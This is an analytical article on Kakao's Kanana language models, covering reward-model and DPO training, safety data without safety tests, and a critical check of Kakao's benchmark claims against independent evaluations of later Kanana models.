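Fine-tuning shows a model good answers but not what makes one answer better than another. For that, the team trained a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and produces a score, r. It learns from pairs of answers with a known preference, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A is preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) )

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores one point higher, it has a 73% chance of being the preferred answer, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the preferences in the data.

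The team trained several reward models. To choose one, it had a language model write several answers to each request, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. A benchmark judge graded the selected answers, and the team kept the reward model whose selections got the best grades.

This is a sensible way to find a useful reward model, but it makes the chat results less convincing. The team doesn't name the judge it used here. If it was GPT-4o, which also graded the final chat tests, Kakao chose its reward model partly for agreement with GPT-4o's judgments. Higher chat scores could then reflect GPT-4o's preferences as well as better answers.

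### Direct preference optimization

The usual next step had been reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns to raise their reward without straying too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to learn from the pairs directly. DPO, as they called it, minimizes this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)] − β log [π(l) ÷ π_ref(l)] )

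Here w is the better answer and l the worse one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model made before this training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the better answer twice as likely as before and the worse one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

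DPO doesn't need a separate reward model because the probabilities already contain one:

1. For any reward r, the reinforcement learning problem has a known best solution, in which π is proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β).
2. Turned around, this gives r = β log(π ÷ π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request.
3. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so the extra term, which would be very expensive to calculate, cancels out.

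What remains is the DPO loss.

Kakao's team first ran DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs. It then switched to online DPO, in which the model being trained writes new answers and the reward model's scores determine which are better and worse. The new pairs therefore reflect the model's current mistakes, whereas a fixed set becomes outdated as training continues.

Kakao's team kept the model from the fixed-pairs stage as the reference in every round. Some earlier work replaced the reference with a newer version after each round, but the team found that this made answers undesirably long. It gives no figures for length. A fixed reference limits the model's total drift, while an updated one limits only the drift in each round. Keeping the reference fixed probably also made the chat scores more trustworthy, since language models used as judges tend to favour long answers.

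One of the team's examples shows how the model responded after each of the three stages to a request to put four dates into year/month/day format. After fine-tuning, the model wrote a Python program and listed its supposed output, but three of the four lines didn't match what the program would print. After the first DPO stage, it wrote a better program, but two lines of the output were still wrong. After online DPO, it gave the four dates directly and correctly, then added a muddled note about ambiguity. Because the team selected this example, it can't show how often the model improved like this.

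### Safety training without a safety test

The 96,000 safety examples, 8% of the total, cover ethics, privacy, toxicity and bias. *Kanana* reports twelve tests of the instruct models, but none measures safety, so readers can't tell how often the models complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The later stages could have changed either rate, because preference training rewards responses that the reward model scores highly, and the team chose the reward model by its benchmark results.

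Other Korean developers have published such tests. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), from the telecoms company KT, reports the share of safe responses for each type of risk and uses a Korean dataset to check for excessive refusal. Both measures matter because a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

A later model, Kanana Essence 1.5, scored higher than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks in an evaluation that South Korea's science ministry released in December 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

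In August 2026 Kakao published its own safety scores for two small Kanana-2 models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. Both scored 0.70, while similar-sized Gemma and Qwen models scored between 0.58 and 0.68. Kakao had helped to develop the benchmark, chose the competing models and used an AI judge, so a narrow lead over Gemma isn't strong evidence that its models are safer. It also announced the results three weeks after releasing the models, though it plans to test future models before release. The results don't measure the safety of the original three Kanana models.

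### Three specialized versions

The team also adapted its models for search, for answering from documents and for using other software. The search version of Nano turns texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. It scored 65.00 on Korean retrieval, ahead of the larger Qwen2.5 3B at 62.10, but trailed it in English by 51.56 to 54.00. For retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents supplied with the question, the team trained Essence to stick to the documents. This raised its grounding score from 40.66 to 63.09 on FACTs, an English test, and from 32.63 to 65.33 on Kakao's own 115-question Korean test. But helpfulness on the Korean test fell from 55.86 to 52.67, so the team merged the model's parameters with those of the ordinary instruct model. Helpfulness recovered to 57.32, while grounding dropped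 to 53.09 in English and 57.38 in Korean. The merge therefore undid almost half of the English grounding gain and about a quarter of the Korean one, a large loss for a model whose main job is to stay faithful to its sources. The function-calling version, built on the 8B model, writes requests that other programs can carry out. On a Korean test that Kakao designed, it was right 88% of the time on single requests and 89% in longer conversations, compared with 93% and 95% for GPT-4o.

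## Do the benchmark claims hold up, and how was the report received?

In Kakao's own tests, Flag was the best model of its size at Korean chat and at questions about Korea. LG's EXAONE models beat the smaller Kanana models, Essence and Nano, in Korean chat, and all three Kanana models were far behind the leaders in mathematics. Some of Kakao's comparisons with rivals are wrong or depend heavily on the test procedure. Outsiders seem to have tested only later Kanana models.

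### The base models

LG released no base version of EXAONE 3.5, so Kakao's team used the instruct model instead and left out its code and mathematics scores.

| Test | Flag 32.5B | Qwen2.5 32B | Gemma 2 27B | EXAONE-3.5-32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.68 | 83.10 | 75.45 | 72.68 | 78.93 |
| KMMLU | 62.10 | 63.15 | 51.16 | 46.36 | 53.00 |
| HAE-RAE | 90.47 | 75.16 | 69.11 | 82.22 | 76.35 |
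| HumanEval | 51.22 | 50.00 | 51.22 | | 57.32 |
| MBPP | 63.40 | 73.40 | 64.60 | | 66.60 |
| GSM8K | 70.05 | 82.41 | 74.37 | | 81.73 |
| Average | 69.15 | 71.20 | 64.32 | | 68.99 |

*Kanana* states that Flag outperforms Llama 3.1 70B on knowledge tests "such as MMLU and KMMLU". That is wrong for MMLU, where Flag is 1.25 points behind as a base model and 2.4 behind as an instruct model. The KMMLU half is right, and a nine-point lead over a model that took about twelve times the computation is impressive without the MMLU claim. (There are smaller slips too. Essence's KMMLU score is 50.57 in one table and 50.67 in another.)

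Flag's average depends a lot on HAE-RAE. Without that test, Flag averages 64.89 and Qwen2.5 32B averages 70.41. Even Qwen2.5 7B, which has less than a quarter of Flag's parameters, averages slightly higher than Flag, at 65.93. HAE-RAE is a fair test for a company whose users are mostly Korean, and Kakao's results on it are remarkable. Nano scored 77.09, higher than Qwen2.5 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. But for anyone who wants a general-purpose model, the individual scores are more useful than the average.

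The team plots this average against training computation to claim a new "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other model scores higher with less training computation. That claim holds for Flag with or without HAE-RAE. Qwen2.5 7B took about 45% more computation than Flag, and among rivals with a full set of scores, none that took less computation had a higher average.

### The instruct models

The first three columns are chat tests marked out of ten, two in Korean and one in English.

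| Model | LogicKor | KoMT-Bench | MT-Bench | MMLU | HumanEval+ | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kanana Flag 32.5B** | 9.524 | 8.058 | 8.356 | 81.08 | 77.44 | 57.82 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.988 | 7.847 | 8.331 | 84.40 | 82.32 | 81.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 8.869 | 7.373 | 8.088 | 78.01 | 70.12 | 53.80 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 9.202 | 7.907 | 8.375 | 78.30 | 78.66 | 76.80 |
| **Kanana Essence 9.8B** | 8.964 | 7.706 | 7.769 | 70.64 | 72.56 | 42.24 |
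| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.952 | 6.808 | 7.625 | 77.23 | 73.78 | 75.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.643 | 7.029 | 7.633 | 73.47 | 59.76 | 48.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.512 | 5.336 | 7.500 | 71.18 | 60.98 | 49.86 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 9.357 | 8.013 | 8.213 | 72.62 | 79.27 | 73.50 |
| **Kanana Nano 2.1B** | 7.964 | 5.857 | 6.400 | 52.48 | 63.41 | 29.26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.488 | 5.274 | 6.969 | 69.18 | 67.68 | 65.72 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.917 | 4.835 | 7.225 | 57.69 | 35.37 | 21.68 |
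| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.452 | 3.967 | 7.050 | 56.09 | 56.71 | 38.18 |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 8.941 | 7.223 | 7.919 | 63.19 | 70.73 | 64.04 |

Flag led its size class on five of the twelve instruct tests: both Korean chat tests, both Korean knowledge tests and IFEval. Qwen2.5 32B also led on five, and EXAONE-3.5-32B led on two. In their own size classes, Essence led only on HAE-RAE, and Nano led only on HAE-RAE and KMMLU.

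EXAONE's small models were very good at Korean chat. The 2.4-billion-parameter version nearly matched Essence on LogicKor with a quarter as many parameters. The EXAONE models took more computation to train than their Kanana counterparts, but a company choosing a chatbot in early 2025 would have cared more about the cost of running it, which depends mainly on the model's size.

Mathematics is the clearest weakness. Flag was 24 points behind Qwen2.5 32B on MATH, and it also lost to Qwen2.5 3B and EXAONE-3.5-2.4B, models less than a tenth of its size. Kakao's team acknowledges the problem and planned to fix it with better data. The team's description of the models as "competitive" in English is fair for Flag but generous for Nano, which came last in its class on both MMLU and MT-Bench. (Nano was also the smallest model in that class.)

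The HAE-RAE wins for Essence and Nano could also be due to chance. Every instruct score on HAE-RAE is a multiple of 1/176, which implies that the one category used had only 176 questions. Essence beat EXAONE-3.5-7.8B by two questions, and Nano beat Qwen2.5 3B by two. Flag beat EXAONE-3.5-32B by 28 questions, which is too many to attribute to chance.

The team claims in its conclusion "state-of-the-art performance" on KMMLU, HAE-RAE and KoMT-Bench. Flag scored highest of all the models the team tested on HAE-RAE. Qwen2.5 72B scored higher than Flag on the other two, so there the claim holds at most among models of Flag's size.

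### Why KMMLU gives two different answers

Flag scores about a point below Qwen2.5 32B on KMMLU in Kakao's base-model test, but almost five points above it in the instruct test. The appendix to *Kanana* helps explain the difference, because it also reports scores for instruct models under the base-model procedure, which gives five worked examples before each question.

| Instruct model | KMMLU, five examples | KMMLU, written reasoning |
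|---|---|---|
| Kanana Flag 32.5B | 62.08 | 64.19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 61.20 | 59.37 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 46.36 | 55.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.80 | 39.08 |
| Kanana Nano 2.1B | 42.92 | 38.51 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.51 | 38.33 |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 43.58 | 14.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 33.48 | 6.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.44 | 3.07 |

In the second column, the last three models score far below the 25 or so that guessing would give, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their scores. The prompt for that test, written in Korean, told the model to summarize its reasoning and end with a fixed Korean sentence containing the letter of its answer. A grading program that looks for that sentence would mark a correct answer in any other form as wrong. Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.09 on MMLU with the same kind of prompt in English, so it could follow such an instruction in English but apparently not in Korean.

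This probably affected larger models as well. Llama 3.1 70B lost almost 14 points on KMMLU when it had to write out its reasoning, although its MMLU score rose by a point.

Kakao's team gave no examples because it wanted to see what the instruct models could do unaided, and failing to follow a Korean instruction is a real defect in a model meant for Korean users. But the scores in the second column reflect both knowledge and the ability to follow a format. With five examples, Nano drops from first in its class to third, behind Qwen2.5 3B and EXAONE-3.5-2.4B, and Flag's lead over Qwen2.5 32B shrinks to 0.88 points. Flag and Qwen2.5 32B are best regarded as level on Korean expert knowledge, which is still a good result for Flag because it trained on much less text.

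### How far to trust the chat scores

The chat results include no human ratings to check GPT-4o's grades against. Kakao may also have chosen its reward model partly for agreement with GPT-4o, which would favour Kanana over rivals whose developers used a different judge.

The tests are also small. The LogicKor averages are all consistent with 84 answers scored in whole numbers, which would mean Flag lost only 40 of 840 possible points. A test that easy leaves little room to separate the best models. On MT-Bench, EXAONE-3.5-32B's lead of 0.019 over Flag amounts to three points across 160 answers, which is too small to be meaningful.

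Language models can be reliable graders when they have a correct answer to compare against. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with exact matching on 70,431 mathematics answers in *KCSAT-ML*, and the two agreed 99.31% of the time. This result doesn't carry over to LogicKor or MT-Bench, because open-ended chat has no answer key.

### Did Kakao treat its rivals fairly?

A developer can make its own model look better by testing competitors carelessly. Trillion Labs, which competes with Kakao, tested four of the same rival models for its *Trillion 7B Technical Report*, so we can check Kakao's scores for them against its results. The KMMLU scores here are from the five-example version.

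| Model | KMMLU, Kakao | KMMLU, Trillion | LogicKor, Kakao | LogicKor, Trillion | MATH, Kakao | MATH, Trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 45.30 | 45.39 | 9.357 | 9.25 | 73.50 | 70.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.56 | 46.66 | 8.643 | 8.33 | 48.10 | 41.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.22 | 41.41 | 6.512 | 6.45 | 49.86 | 38.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.13 | 50.15 | 7.952 | 7.99 | 75.22 | 71.50 |

The KMMLU scores agree to within 0.2 points. On MATH, all four rivals did better in Kakao's tests than in Trillion's, so Kakao didn't handicap them there. Chat scores can vary more. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.50 on MT-Bench in Kakao's tests and 6.32 in Trillion's, a gap several times larger than Flag's lead over any close rival on the Korean chat tests. The two developers still rank the four models in the same order on both Korean chat tests.

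This makes a rough comparison with Trillion's model reasonable, though it doesn't verify Kanana's own scores. Under the same five-example procedure, Trillion 7B scored 48.09 on KMMLU and 63.52 on MMLU, while the instruct version of Essence scored 49.95 and 66.45. Essence was clearly better at chat and mathematics. But Trillion, another Korean developer, came within about three points on the knowledge tests in the same year, with a little over half of Essence's training computation by the usual formula.

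*KORMo* provides a looser comparison. Its model is about the size of Essence and learned Korean mostly from machine-written text. After extra training on reasoning, it scored 67.96 on MMLU, close to the Essence base model's 67.61, but it was four points behind on KMMLU, at 46.48, and almost 17 behind on HAE-RAE, at 68.29. The prompts may differ, but a gap that large fits the idea that models learn facts about Korea mostly from text that Koreans wrote.

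### Press and research reception

Asia Business Daily relayed Kakao's announcement in its coverage of the February 2025 release, including the cost claim. The only person it quoted was Byunghak Kim, who led Kanana's performance work at Kakao and called the models comparable to "global AI models such as LLaMA and Gemma". Those two were easier comparisons than Qwen and EXAONE, which beat Kanana on many of Kakao's own tests and which the article doesn't mention.

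Developers cite the technical report for at least 24 models shared online, though some of these are probably Kakao's own. Other Korean developers were using similar methods at about the same time. KT, for instance, trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch and enlarged it to 11.5 billion by depth up-scaling, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models*. Depth up-scaling came from Upstage, so KT's use of it isn't evidence of Kakao's influence.

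Nobody appears to have reproduced the training results. That would be hard because Kakao released finished small models but not the 3 trillion tokens of training data. Reproducing the scores would be much easier, at least for Nano, which anyone can download. However, the outside tests described below used later Kanana models, and the original Flag and Essence seem to have no independent scores.

### Independent tests of the successors

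In *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) at Naver Cloud and Seoul National University tested two models from the next generation, Kanana 1.5. They argue that multiple-choice tests such as HAE-RAE have become too easy to separate the best models and let models guess or eliminate options. They used 938 short questions on Korean culture, each with a single correct answer. People wrote the questions, which were then checked in two stages. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of four strong commercial models got it wrong. Each model answered every question three times, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones.

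| Model | Correct (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B | 31.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| Kanana 1.5 8B | 27.7 | 1.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 17.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.6 | 0.2 |
| Kanana 1.5 2.1B | 14.6 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 2.1 |

This is the best outside evidence that Kakao's models know a lot about Korea for their size. The 8B model nearly matched Gemma 3 27B, and the 2.1B model beat Qwen 3 32B. Naver had no reason to favor Kakao's models, though its own model came first, and that result calls for a little caution.

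Kanana 1.5 8B had a serious problem with confidence on the same test. It answered 71% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer only about one in eighty. Ko and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and Kanana's ratings differed from its actual accuracy by 64 points on average. The other models had much the same problem, and HyperCLOVA X did only slightly better.

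Mathematics still looks weak in the next generation, Kanana-2. Park and colleagues, from Naver Cloud and KAIST, tested it on 339 problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. They converted multiple-choice questions to short-answer form, which removes most of the benefit of guessing, and gave the text-only models a machine transcription of each problem.

| Model | Setting | Score (%) | Average tokens written |
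|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana-2-30B-A3B Instruct | Answer only | 5.6 | 9 |
| Kanana-2-30B-A3B Instruct | Allowed to reason | 27.1 | 1,324 |
| Kanana-2-30B-A3B Thinking | Allowed to reason | 45.4 | 9,875 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Allowed to reason | 62.2 | 4,063 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | Allowed to reason | 74.0 | 7,678 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | Allowed to reason | 64.3 | 8,558 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | Allowed to reason | 39.8 | 2,396 |

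Kanana-2's reasoning version scored almost 29 points below the Qwen model of the same size, despite generating more text, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters also beat it easily. It outscored EXAONE 4.0 32B, so Kakao had overtaken at least one LG model in a subject where EXAONE 3.5 had been far ahead. About a quarter of the problems include a figure that a transcription may not convey, but this limitation also applied to the Qwen models in the table.

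### What Kakao kept and changed

Kakao released Kanana 1.5 in May 2025, within three months of the original models. It was better at code and mathematics, but the new commercial licence probably mattered more to companies, which until then could study Kakao's open model but not build a product on it.

Kanana-2, from December 2025, switched to a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into parallel parts and sends each token through only a few of them. The "30B-A3B" in the name means the model has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, so each token takes roughly a tenth of the compute it would in an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model. Depth up-scaling had saved Kakao 11%, but the two savings aren't equivalent, since a mixture of experts is usually weaker than an ordinary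 model with the same total size. Kanana-2 also introduced Kakao's own tokenizer.

Kakao still used pruning and distillation for its small Kanana-2 models of July 2026, while its largest in-house model grew to almost five times the size of Flag.
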